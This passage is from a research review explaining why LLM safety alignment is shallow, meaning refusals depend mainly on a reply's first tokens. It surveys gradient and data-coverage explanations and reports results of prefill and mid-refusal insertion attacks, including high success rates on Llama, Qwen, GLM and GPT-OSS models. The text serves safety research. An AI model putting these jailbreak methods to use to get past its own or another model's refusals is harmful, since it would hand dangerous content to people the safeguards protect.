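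Shallowness also differs from a failure to recognise harm, although the two can produce the same harmful reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. They compared internal representations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template markers that follow the instruction. A harmful request that the model went on to answer still resembled the harmful requests it refused at the end of the instruction, but resembled the requests it accepted at the end of the prompt.

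To check that these patterns affect behaviour, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether an instruction could cause harm, wording the question so that "yes" would sound like agreement and "no" like refusal. Shifting the representation of a harmless instruction towards "harmful" made the models answer that it could cause harm. Shifting it towards "refuse" generally left their answer unchanged, even though the same shift makes models refuse harmless requests. The two representations therefore have different effects, and a model can represent an instruction as harmful without refusing it.

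In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended this analysis to the reply. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three kinds of successful attack: giving the model a persona, rewording the request, and disguising the request as code. The persona attack left the harmfulness signal in the prompt intact but suppressed the refusal signal. Rewording suppressed the harmfulness signal, and the code disguise suppressed both. Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, both signals came back strongly under the persona and rewording attacks, but the model kept writing the harmful answer. Under the code disguise, they came back only moderately.

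In the rewording and code attacks, the model at first doesn't recognize the request as harmful because the prompt contains too little to show it. The failure that follows is closer to shallow alignment. By then the harmful text is in the model's context and its representations register it, but they don't change what it writes. Yuan and colleagues similarly note that a model deciding from the request alone may lack information that only appears once the answer is under way.

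The word "recognise" may be too strong. Chua and colleagues find the harmfulness signal in the reply by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so the signal may partly reflect subject matter. The question-answering test by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence that models represent harm itself, but it covers requests rather than replies.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that alignment changes a model less than it seems to predates the work on refusals. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which style or format to use with users. If this is right, a few good examples should be enough to align a model. The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 such examples, and people judged its answers as good as or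 better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful or toxic requests. The resulting model replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. That fits the idea that a base model can already refuse and needs only a little training to do it, though 30 prompts are too few to conclude much more.

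The superficial alignment hypothesis concerns what alignment teaches, whereas shallow alignment concerns where in the reply the teaching takes effect. Neither implies the other. For example, a purely stylistic change, such as a habit of writing in bullet points, could affect predictions throughout a reply. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis never defined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", so its supporters have cited different kinds of evidence for it: how few examples alignment needs, how few parameters it changes, or how well prompting can replace it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to separate and measure the superficial part of what alignment teaches. That part accounts for much of what alignment achieves, especially in safety and in reducing toxicity,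 but not all of it.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, connected the hypothesis to individual tokens. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing the most likely token, and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens ranked first in the base model, and 92.2% ranked in the top three. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were stylistic words such as "However" and "Here", and "cannot" was among the most frequent.

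Other kinds of training can also change only a small share of tokens. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to a model fine-tuned on reasoning data built from code, and found that 5.5% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three predictions. After reinforcement learning, only 0.2% did.

Lin and colleagues also found that the KL divergence between the models fell as the reply went on. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice was, on average, among the base model's top five. Lin and colleagues were not studying safety in particular, and the predictions of two models reading the same text may converge whatever the text is about, because the models share more context as it grows. Some of the decline that Qi and colleagues measured for harmful answers could come from this general effect.

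In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens at each position that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did. In harmful contexts the count fell from 45 at the first few positions to 35 from the fifteenth onwards, and in harmless ones it fell from 30 to 25. These declines are similar in proportion, which suggests that much of the decline is not specific to harmful contexts. The count also stayed higher in harmful contexts at later positions, so the effects of alignment there had not disappeared. The comparison is rough because the base model was Llama 3.1 and the chat model was Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of version. Most of the favoured tokens were also punctuation and formatting, so a higher count needn't mean more safety.

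### Does safety depend only on the early tokens?

Measurements on newer models mostly confirm that predictions differ most at the start of the reply. For an aligned Llama-3.1-8B, Bach and colleagues report a divergence of about 1.8 on HEx-PHI early on and 0.5 later. The later divergence is still more than a quarter of the earlier one.

Safety can depend on more than the opening even when the average divergence is very low. For example, at one position in every twenty of a harmful answer, a model might have a 30% chance of switching to a refusal, where its base model has a 0.1% chance. If nothing else differs, the divergence is about 1.46 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 0.07. Over 100 tokens the model has five chances to switch, and it does so 83% of the time. It would usually recover even though its divergence profile would look flat after the opening.

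The opposite mistake is also possible, because a large late divergence may reflect only tone or formatting. Recovery is a behaviour, and the evidence that most models of this kind can't recover comes mainly from forcing them to begin their replies with harmful text. When Qi and colleagues tested aligned models this way, the share of harmful replies rose from almost zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer.

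The identity of a token also matters, as well as its position. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a copy of itself that had safety instructions in its context. Both were run on replies that the model had generated to 500 harmful requests without those instructions. The divergence between their predictions peaked in the first ten tokens and faded after the thirtieth. Even allowing for position, it was especially high at particular tokens, including words that signal compliance, such as "Sure", and markers for titles and bold text. The two copies had identical parameters, so the early peak can't be explained by where safety training changed the model. It seems to reflect where a reply to a harmful request becomes an answer or a refusal.

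In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence against taking "only early tokens" literally. They inserted the assistant header into the middle of a reply. A simple classifier applied to the model's representation of the header then distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, across several model families. The same kind of classifier did worse on the last ordinary token of the reply. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rarely refused after a long harmful opening, but inserting the header made it refuse more than 95% of the time, even 500 tokens in.

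In an ordinary reply, the first few tokens are also the tokens right after the header, so a profile by position cannot separate the effect of coming early from the effect of following the header. Inserting a header partway through a reply does separate them. A refusal that starts there, 500 tokens into the reply, still comes right after the cue that preceded refusals in training. For these models, it is therefore more accurate to say that refusing depends on the start of a turn than that safety information exists only there.

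A model may represent harmful text accurately but have little tendency to stop writing it, so the classifier's success doesn't show hidden good behaviour. The classifier also worked almost perfectly on a DeepSeek reasoning model that was less inclined to refuse when the header reappeared.

### Models that decide somewhere else

In reasoning models, the decision to refuse can come well before the opening words of the refusal. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four such models generate five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 prompts, then five replies from each trace. Replies from the same trace agreed on whether to refuse much more than replies to the same prompt did overall, so the reasoning helps determine whether the model refuses.

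The researchers then took 32 prompts per model for which compliance depended on the reasoning, and restarted two of the models from successive points in that reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the first few sentences usually determined whether it complied. On one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 out of 1. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included explicit reasoning about safety policies, the outcome was determined more gradually. The distilled model's dependence on its opening sentences closely resembles shallow alignment, but in the reasoning rather than the reply.

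In other reasoning models, the tendency to refuse weakens at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* tracks a refusal score, a classifier's estimate of how likely the model is to refuse, based on its internal representations. In several poorly aligned models, the score rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped abruptly at the markers that close the reasoning, just before the visible reply. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. A measurement that began with the first visible token would miss this drop.

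Some recent training methods produce a different KL profile. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout replies to safety prompts but low on general prompts. Safety training therefore doesn't always produce an early peak. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before committing to an answer. The aligned model diverges from an unaligned counterpart in the same framework throughout the assessment, most of all near the token that states the decision, and the two then converge. It diverges from the base model from the first token to the last. The profile thus depends on the reference model, and a comparison with the base model alone would have hidden where the safety training acted.

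Diffusion language models start from a masked reply and fill it in over a series of steps rather than writing from left to right, so a token near the beginning may be settled late. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) tracks whether refusal words are among the leading candidates for the first 16 positions in two such models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B. They often were, even when the final reply was unsafe. Safety seemed to depend on when the model committed to these words and whether they remained strong candidates until then, so in these models a refusal can fail at the first position late in generation.

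## Why loss on the whole refusal can still teach only its opening

Response-only loss usually gives every token of a refusal the same weight. In the 325-token refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the words "I cannot" account for less than 1% of the total weight. Safety fine-tuning still usually changes the model's predictions most at the start of the reply. Part of the reason may be that the later tokens of a refusal are easy to predict, so training has little to correct there. Another part is that the training examples never put the model in the middle of a harmful answer.

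### How much one token teaches

The last layer of a language model gives each vocabulary token $v$ a score $z_v$, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the target token is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}.$$

To see how training changes the logits, differentiate this with respect to $z_v$. The first term contributes $-1$ if $v$ is the target and 0 otherwise. The second contributes $e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is just $p_v$. The gradient, which *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) derives in the same way, is therefore

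$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y].$$

The last symbol is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Over the whole vocabulary, the gradient is therefore the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target, which lists these values. A training step moves against the gradient, raising the target's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowering every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The total decrease is also proportional to $1 - p_y$, so this quantity, the token's prediction error, is a convenient measure of how much the model can learn from the token.

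In the short refusal from the first section, "I" had a probability of 0.05 and "with" had a probability of 0.90. Their losses differ by a factor of nearly thirty, but their errors are 0.95 and 0.10, which differ by a factor of 9.5. The error never exceeds 1, even though the loss can grow without limit. A token weight multiplies the error, so doubling the weight of a token with a probability of 0.95 only raises its contribution from 0.05 to 0.10. The effect on the model's parameters also depends on how strongly the logits respond to those parameters, but a small error generally means a small change.

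*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the same formula and concludes that fine-tuning weights all tokens equally. The weights are equal, but the gradients they multiply can be very unequal. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that, in one dataset of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, about 55% of tokens had a loss below 0.1 (a probability above about 0.90) before training. After training the share was about 75%, and a minority of harder tokens supplied most of the learning signal.

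Refusals may be similarly lopsided because of teacher forcing, the standard practice of supplying the correct earlier tokens while the model predicts the next one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) builds this practice into its analysis of fine-tuning. When a base model predicts the tenth token of a refusal in training, it is given the first nine, even if it would never have begun to refuse by itself. Base models already continue refusals well.

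### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu and colleagues base their formal explanation of shallow alignment on what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue along the path a text has already taken. A base model has this property on a dataset if, for any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model gives every next token in the data a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They assume that the property holds both for refusals and for harmful replies to the same requests.

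1. A nearly certain prediction barely responds to small changes in the logits. If one token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits has a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) below $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
2. Suppose that the logits' own sensitivity to the parameters never exceeds some constant $C$. The late probabilities' sensitivity to the parameters then stays below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
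3. The loss gradient from one late refusal token is therefore below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$. For a reply of length $T$, all the late tokens together contribute at most $T - t_c$ times that.
4. One training step hardly changes the late predictions, so they remain nearly certain, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$. The same reasoning then applies to the next step, and so on for a fixed number of steps.

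According to the theorem, the early positions dominate the gradient, and training leaves the late predictions within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. The theorem also covers direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. On this account, the model learns to begin a refusal but finishes it much as the base model would. For the same reason, it also finishes a harmful answer that someone else has begun.

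Any finite reply satisfies the definition trivially, because $t_c$ can be the position of its last token, so the argument is useful only if near-certainty begins early in the reply. The theorem also limits the learning rate, and therefore how far training may move the parameters in total. Suppose the late tokens start at a probability of 0.95, the tolerance is 0.1, and the logits at the opening are no more sensitive than those later on. The limit then allows the probability of any opening token to change by at most about 0.12. Real safety training turns an unlikely opening into a nearly certain one, so the guarantee would stop applying well before training had made that change. The late predictions might still stay close to the base model's after that, since the bounds are loose, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

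Lyu and colleagues' own measurements raise a bigger difficulty. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful reply, and recorded the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. For both kinds of reply, the average probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, far below the near-certainty assumed.

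Lyu and colleagues treat this as a softer version of the same property. They point out that a probability of 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where the remaining probability covers many other ways of saying the same thing. That is a reasonable description of the model's behavior, since once it has begun to refuse, it will probably keep refusing in some wording. But the bound on the gradient is still weak, because cross-entropy treats a synonym as an error like any other wrong token. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound for one late token is $2C$. This is looser than the limit given by the logit formula, which shows that even the worst possible prediction can't produce a gradient above $\sqrt{2}\,C$, or about $1.4C$.

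### Adding up the later tokens

A refusal has one first token and many later ones, so the total gradient from each part matters as well as the size of each token's gradient. The table compares an opening token to which the base model gives a very low probability with thirty later tokens at two levels of confidence. Every token has a weight of 1.

| Tokens | Probability of each | Error of each | Sum of errors | Combined size if the gradients are unrelated |
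|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 opening token | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 30 later tokens | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 30 later tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 15 | 2.7 |

If each of the thirty later tokens has a probability of 0.95, each has about a twentieth of the opening's error, but their combined error is larger than the opening's. The two would be equal if the later tokens' average probability were about 0.967. At 0.5, their combined error is fifteen times the opening's. Because the error depends linearly on the probability, this sum is the same whether all thirty tokens have a probability of 0.5 or half are nearly certain and half nearly impossible.

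Sums of errors overstate the later tokens' effect if their gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. The last column shows the opposite extreme, in which the thirty gradients are unrelated and their combined size grows only with the square root of their number. The opening then outweighs the later tokens at 0.95, but they still outweigh it at 0.5, so small gradients per token aren't enough to show that the opening dominates.

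Repetition across examples might still favour the opening, even if the later tokens are not nearly certain. If 256 refusals all begin with the same unlikely token, their opening errors push the model in much the same direction and add up to about 253. The 7,680 later tokens, at a probability of 0.5, could combine to between about 44, if their gradients were unrelated, and 3,840, if they all pointed the same way. Real refusals share some later phrases but vary more than their openings do, so the total is presumably between these figures. This remains a conjecture, because Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities, not gradients.

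Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position, but they were training a model to comply with harmful requests, not to refuse them. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, the loss and the gradient were both much larger at the first few tokens. The logit formula predicts this, because a model that has learned to refuse assigns very low probability to a harmful opening. We can't infer from their result how the gradients compare when a base model first learns to refuse.

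The opening's share of the gradient should shrink as training continues. Once the model gives "I" a probability of 0.95, the error on that token is no larger than on a later token with the same probability, and most of the gradient comes from tokens the model still predicts poorly. Unequal gradients therefore better explain why the opening changes first than why later predictions would stay the same after long training.

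### The situations that refusal data leave out

Even a large gradient on the later tokens would teach the model only to continue a refusal, because every term in the weighted loss for a refusal is conditioned on the request and the earlier part of the same refusal. If an attacker forces the reply to begin with harmful text, the model needs a high probability of turning to a refusal given the request and that text. The loss contains no term for this probability, and changing the token weights can't add one. For example, multiplying the weights on tokens 20 to 50 by ten trains the model more strongly to write the middle of a refusal it has already begun.

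Heavier weights could still help indirectly. All the predictions share the same parameters, so making refusal words likelier in one context may make them likelier in another. But this depends on the model generalising from polite refusals to half-written harmful answers, which look very different.

When Qi and colleagues introduced the idea of shallow alignment, they suggested this lack of coverage as an explanation. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the kind of replies people write, and nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer and then refuses to continue. Yuan and colleagues call the same gap a "refusal position bias" in the data. Words such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" nearly always come within the first few tokens of a safe reply, so a model may learn to associate refusing with that position and continue a harmful answer once it is past that point.

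Reinforcement learning trains a model on replies it generates itself, using a reward score to make good ones more likely. A model that sometimes began harmfully could therefore learn to recover, but Qi and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely begins that way. If it does so once in a thousand replies, a run of 10,000 replies to harmful requests contains about ten chances to learn recovery. If the model doesn't recover in one of those ten, that reply contains no success to reinforce.

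*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) shows that when a model's predictions change slightly in one context, the effect on its overall share of safe replies depends on three factors: the probability that the model reaches that context, how uncertain it still is at that point whether the reply will be safe, and how well the change separates safe continuations from unsafe ones. If a model gives a harmful opening a probability of 0.001, then teaching it to recover every time instead of never raises its overall share of safe replies by only 0.1 percentage points, which would barely show up in an ordinary test. But if an attack forces the model to begin with that opening, the same training cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to zero.

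Huang and colleagues connect the first factor to shallow alignment because any particular long beginning is less probable than a short one. But there are also more long beginnings, and the probabilities of all beginnings of a given length add up to 1, so this explains less than it seems to. The second factor, uncertainty, is more helpful. They measure it by multiplying the chance of a safe outcome by the chance of an unsafe one. The product is 0.25 when the two are equally likely but only about 0.01 once a refusal opening has made a safe reply 99% certain, so later changes have little effect on whether the reply is safe.

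Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a stronger result for training that directly minimises expected harm, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. A position contributes to the harm gradient only if the choice of token there affects how harmful the finished reply is likely to be. Young shows that positions contribute nothing beyond the "harm horizon", the point at which the tokens so far have fixed the outcome. Late predictions may still shift because positions share parameters, but Young expects this to add almost nothing to the model's ability to recover. Researchers could test that by measuring the probability of recovery at each position alongside the KL divergence.

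Young's paper contains no experiments, and its strict result holds only if the opening completely determines the outcome. A model that sometimes recovers from a harmful beginning has a later horizon, so it receives some training signal past the opening, though the signal is weak if the model rarely begins that way. The theorem also doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, where every late refusal token adds to the loss whether or not it makes the reply safer.

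Lyu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the coverage explanation. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat twice on the same 256 refusals, mixed with ordinary instructions. In the first run, the context before each refusal was only the harmful request. In the second, it also included the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. They then forced both models to begin their replies to HEx-PHI requests with 50 harmful tokens. The first model continued without a refusal phrase in 80.4% of cases and the second in 9.0%. Both runs had the same target tokens with the same weights, so the added context caused the difference.

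Both runs started from a chat model that could already refuse, so they don't reproduce safety training from scratch. Searching the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases is also a crude test of harm. The result doesn't rule out the gradient explanation either. A refusal is unlikely to follow harmful text, so its first token has a large error there, and adding harmful text gives the model harder targets as well as new situations.

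### The "incomplete learning" account

Bach and colleagues argued in November 2025 that the problem comes from autoregressive training itself. In their account, the learning signal decays along the reply, so safety training thoroughly changes the early positions but only partly changes the later ones. They give two causes for the decay.

The first is path length. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, and Bach and colleagues argue that the attention computations dilute their gradients. This would be more convincing for an older recurrent network, which passes information along one token at a time. In a transformer, the loss on a token passes back through the same number of layers wherever the token falls in the sequence. Attention may spread the part of the gradient that flows to earlier positions more thinly when there are more of them, but the part that flows through the token's own position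 doesn't pass through those earlier positions. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position but report no values for it.

*ShallowDefend* also reports a result that counts against a simple decay with position. Its model diverged most from an unaligned counterpart near the decision token, and overwriting that decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the replacement. For this model at least, training made the largest difference around the token that determined the outcome.

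The second cause, the gradient that flows back from later losses through earlier tokens, is better supported. *AlphaToken* (2026) expresses a token's total gradient as the gradient of its own loss plus a term for each later token whose prediction uses its representation. In a thirty-token refusal, the first token can have 29 of these extra terms, while the last has none.

However, the extra terms adjust the first token's representation to help the model predict the rest of the refusal. They don't directly make the first token more likely, as the account requires. They are also small whenever the model already predicts the later tokens well. The same asymmetry exists in a recipe or a poem, so it might help explain why fine-tuning in general changes early predictions more, but it isn't specific to safety.

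Bach and colleagues count the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does, and they treat this count as a sign of unfinished learning. But probabilities add up to 1, so any two models that differ will have some tokens like this, however complete the training. The count was also highest at the start of the reply, where they say safety training worked best. They attribute this to "training contention" between the two models, but the measure is hard to interpret if a high count can mean either strong or weak training. Their formula for accumulated error has a similar problem, because they treat divergence from the base model as error even though successful safety training produces a large early divergence.

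Their intervention is better evidence. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating a reply, they lowered the logits of the tokens that its base model preferred, in proportion to how strongly it preferred them. The success rate of an attack that forced the first four tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general benchmarks moved by less than two points. Lowering those logits magnifies the differences that later training had already made. The learning therefore looks incomplete, whatever the cause, in the sense that the result suggests the small differences late in a reply do push the model towards safety but are too weak to change what it writes.

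The team then built a similar penalty into training, which cut the success rate of longer forced openings from 90.1% to 14.8% on the same Llama model and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. But this training used harmful replies as context, so it also supplied the situations that ordinary refusal data leave out. The improvement therefore fits the coverage explanation and the decaying-gradient explanation equally well. To separate them, researchers would need to strengthen the gradient on late refusal tokens without adding harmful context, then test whether the model can recover.

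## What forced openings and insertions show

Ordinary refusal data contain no examples in which the model is already partway through a harmful answer. A tester can create that situation by writing the first few tokens of the model's reply, known as a prefill, and letting the model continue.

### The prefill test

The test needs a set of harmful requests, each with a harmful answer from some other source. For a request $x_i$ with harmful answer $h_i$, the tester places the first $k$ tokens of $h_i$ after the assistant header and lets the model write the continuation $\hat{y}_i$. A judge $J$ gives 1 if the result is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Over $N$ requests, the attack success rate is

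$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, \hat{y}_i), \qquad \hat{y}_i \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i, h_{i,\le k}).$$

At $k=0$ no tokens are forced, so this is an ordinary test with no attack. At higher $k$, nothing in the sequence distinguishes the forced tokens from the model's own. If a model's refusals depend entirely on its first few tokens, the rate of harmful responses climbs steeply as $k$ covers those tokens and then levels off. If the model can recover from a harmful start, the rate stays low as $k$ increases.

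Qi and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2024, using their harmful answers to the 330 HEx-PHI instructions. The attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with 5 forced tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Forcing five tokens produced about three quarters of the increase that forcing forty did, as one would expect if the refusals were shallow.

The curve also levels off well below 100%. After 40 harmful tokens, 57% of the replies counted as harmful, whereas the base version of the model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions with no forced opening. Safety training therefore seems to have left some resistance beyond the opening. However, the judge counted only replies that fully met the request, so some of the other 43% may be partial or incoherent answers.

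The number of forced tokens doesn't determine the result by itself. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) forced nine open models to begin their responses with six tokens agreeing to the request. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the attack success rate as scored by a judge model ranged from 17.7% for Llama-2-13B to 95.4% for Mistral-7B. The rate for Llama-2-7B was 27.1%, below the 42.1% that Qi and colleagues found with five tokens. The two teams used different requests, openings and judges, any of which could explain the gap.

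The scoring method can greatly change the result. Xue and colleagues also scored the same replies by searching for refusal phrases. For seven of the nine models, the two methods agreed to within about six percentage points, but for Llama-3.1-8B the phrase search gave 73.1% and the judge model gave 22.9%. The newer Llama models may often have dropped the harmful answer without using one of the listed phrases. A prefill result based on phrase matching alone could therefore be far too high.

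Xue and colleagues then put a few example conversations in the prompt. For Vicuna-7B, examples that refused immediately barely changed the rate, which was 93.7% with them and 92.5% without. Examples in which the assistant began to agree and then refused cut it to 15.2%. The model's parameters never changed, so it could already switch to a refusal partway through a reply when the prompt included examples of this. This fits the idea that ordinary refusals don't cover the situation where the assistant has already begun to agree. The examples worked poorly on Mistral-7B, where the rate stayed at 84.8%, and they made most of the models refuse many harmless requests as well.

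### Who can force an opening

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can force an opening or insert text into a reply, because they control the whole token sequence. They don't need to train the model, and they need very little code. They can also switch off any filter that checks requests or replies, so the model's own training is the main protection left.

Users can prefill a hosted model's reply only if the provider's interface accepts a partial assistant message. Prefilling has ordinary uses, such as making a reply begin in a required format, and Claude's interface allowed it when Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024. Anthropic's current documentation still describes the feature. If the last message in a request has the assistant role, the reply continues directly from it, but models without prefill support return an error. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably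 across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for software that connects to these models, Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefilling, even through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) notes that several other providers' interfaces still support prefilling. Removing the feature stops users from supplying the opening, but it doesn't change the model's predictions after a harmful opening.

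### Newer open-weight models

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published the largest evaluation of prefilling so far. They tested 50 models from six providers, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, Kimi and GLM models. Their main dataset has 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They devised 23 kinds of opening and used five variants of each kind for every request, 115 in total per request. A language model wrote most of the openings.

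Two judge models scored each continuation without seeing the forced opening, and a reply counted as harmful only if both judges considered it substantially useful for causing harm. This is a strict standard for a single reply, but the researchers combined replies in ways that favored the attacker. They counted a kind of opening as successful on a request if any of its five variants worked, and in a second measure they counted the request as answered if any of the 115 openings worked.

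Repeated attempts can succeed without a prefill too, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times with no forced opening. In this control, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful reply at least once to 83% of the requests, which left little room for prefilling to raise that figure. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused much more consistently.

The researchers looked most closely at six large recent models. The most effective single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for four others, including Kimi-K2-Thinking. The rate was much lower only for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, at about 32%. When the attacker could use any of the 115 openings, the rate came close to 100% for most models and reached 75% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. The 57.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat came from different requests and didn't give the attacker the best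 of several openings, so these figures don't show that models have become worse at resisting forced openings since 2024.

The kind of opening made a large difference. Generic agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average across the six models. Agreement that named the request succeeded on 47.1%, and the three most effective kinds, which were more elaborate, averaged between 67% and 74%. Openings with scrambled or broken-up text did badly.

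For about four in five requests, none of the five generic agreeable openings prevented a refusal. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of shallow alignment, in which refusals depend only on the usual first few words. If that were true, replacing those words with any agreeable phrase should prevent a refusal. These models can often refuse after a generic agreement, but much less often once the reply has started to address the harmful topic.

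#### Size and reasoning

Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family. The main exception was a group of Qwen3 reasoning models, where the larger ones were more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues suggest that these models' mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, may be responsible, but the GPT-OSS models share that design and show no such trend. The comparison also used the measure most generous to the attacker, which allowed 115 attempts per request. Attack success rates were close to 100% for most models, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit from size.

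In a reasoning model, a forced opening can go at the start of the reasoning or at the start of the final answer. When the researchers forced the start of the reasoning in the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, successful attacks usually produced the harmful content in the reasoning, and the models often then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the reasoning contained organised, usable instructions, and someone running the model locally can read it. A service that hides the reasoning from users would expose much less. The late refusals also show that a model can go back to refusing after a long harmful passage, at least when a marker closes the reasoning and a new part of the reply begins.

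GPT-OSS-120B resisted forced reasoning quite well, giving harmful replies to 25% of requests even when all 115 openings were available. When the researchers skipped the reasoning and forced the start of the final answer, the rate rose to at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. An opening tailored to the model's own way of reasoning lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points and still succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests. The 25% rate therefore applies to generic openings and greatly overstates how well the model's reasoning protects it from someone who studies the model first.

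The evaluation's limits affect how much danger these rates imply. Most of the requests call for general information and little reasoning. The researchers relied on automated judges and didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. People who have a model's weights can also edit the weights to remove its refusals, and when the researchers tested edited versions of three models, the rates were 78% to 98%. Prefilling therefore gives these people an easier way to do what they could already do.

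### Harmful text inside a refusal

A prefill replaces the refusal opening, so it can't show what happens when the opening is intact and the harmful text comes later. Lyu and colleagues tested this in 2026 with what they call random insertion. They cut off a refusal at a random point, added the beginning of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. On HEx-PHI, this succeeded in more than 75% of cases for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it. Longer insertions generally succeeded more often, but even ten harmful tokens could redirect a refusal.

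The most informative comparison uses the version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, described earlier, whose extra refusal training included no harmful answers. The table gives the attack success rate for harmful text of the same lengths in both positions.

| Harmful tokens | At the start of the reply | Inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 75 | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| 100 | 84.3% | 85.8% |

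The differences between the columns are no larger than the variation between training runs, so having part of its own refusal in context gave the model no measurable protection. Unlike the prefill results, the insertion test shows that starting every reply to a harmful request with a refusal wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, because the model can leave a refusal as readily as it continues one. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to autoregressive consistency.

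The exact rates are doubtful, because searching the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases is especially unreliable when the reply has already refused once. If the model resumed explaining why the request is dangerous without announcing its refusal again, it would count as having complied. This probably affects the prefill column less, since a model that hasn't yet refused has more reason to use a stock phrase. The true compliance rate for insertions could therefore be lower than the rate for prefills. A judge that read the continuations could settle this.

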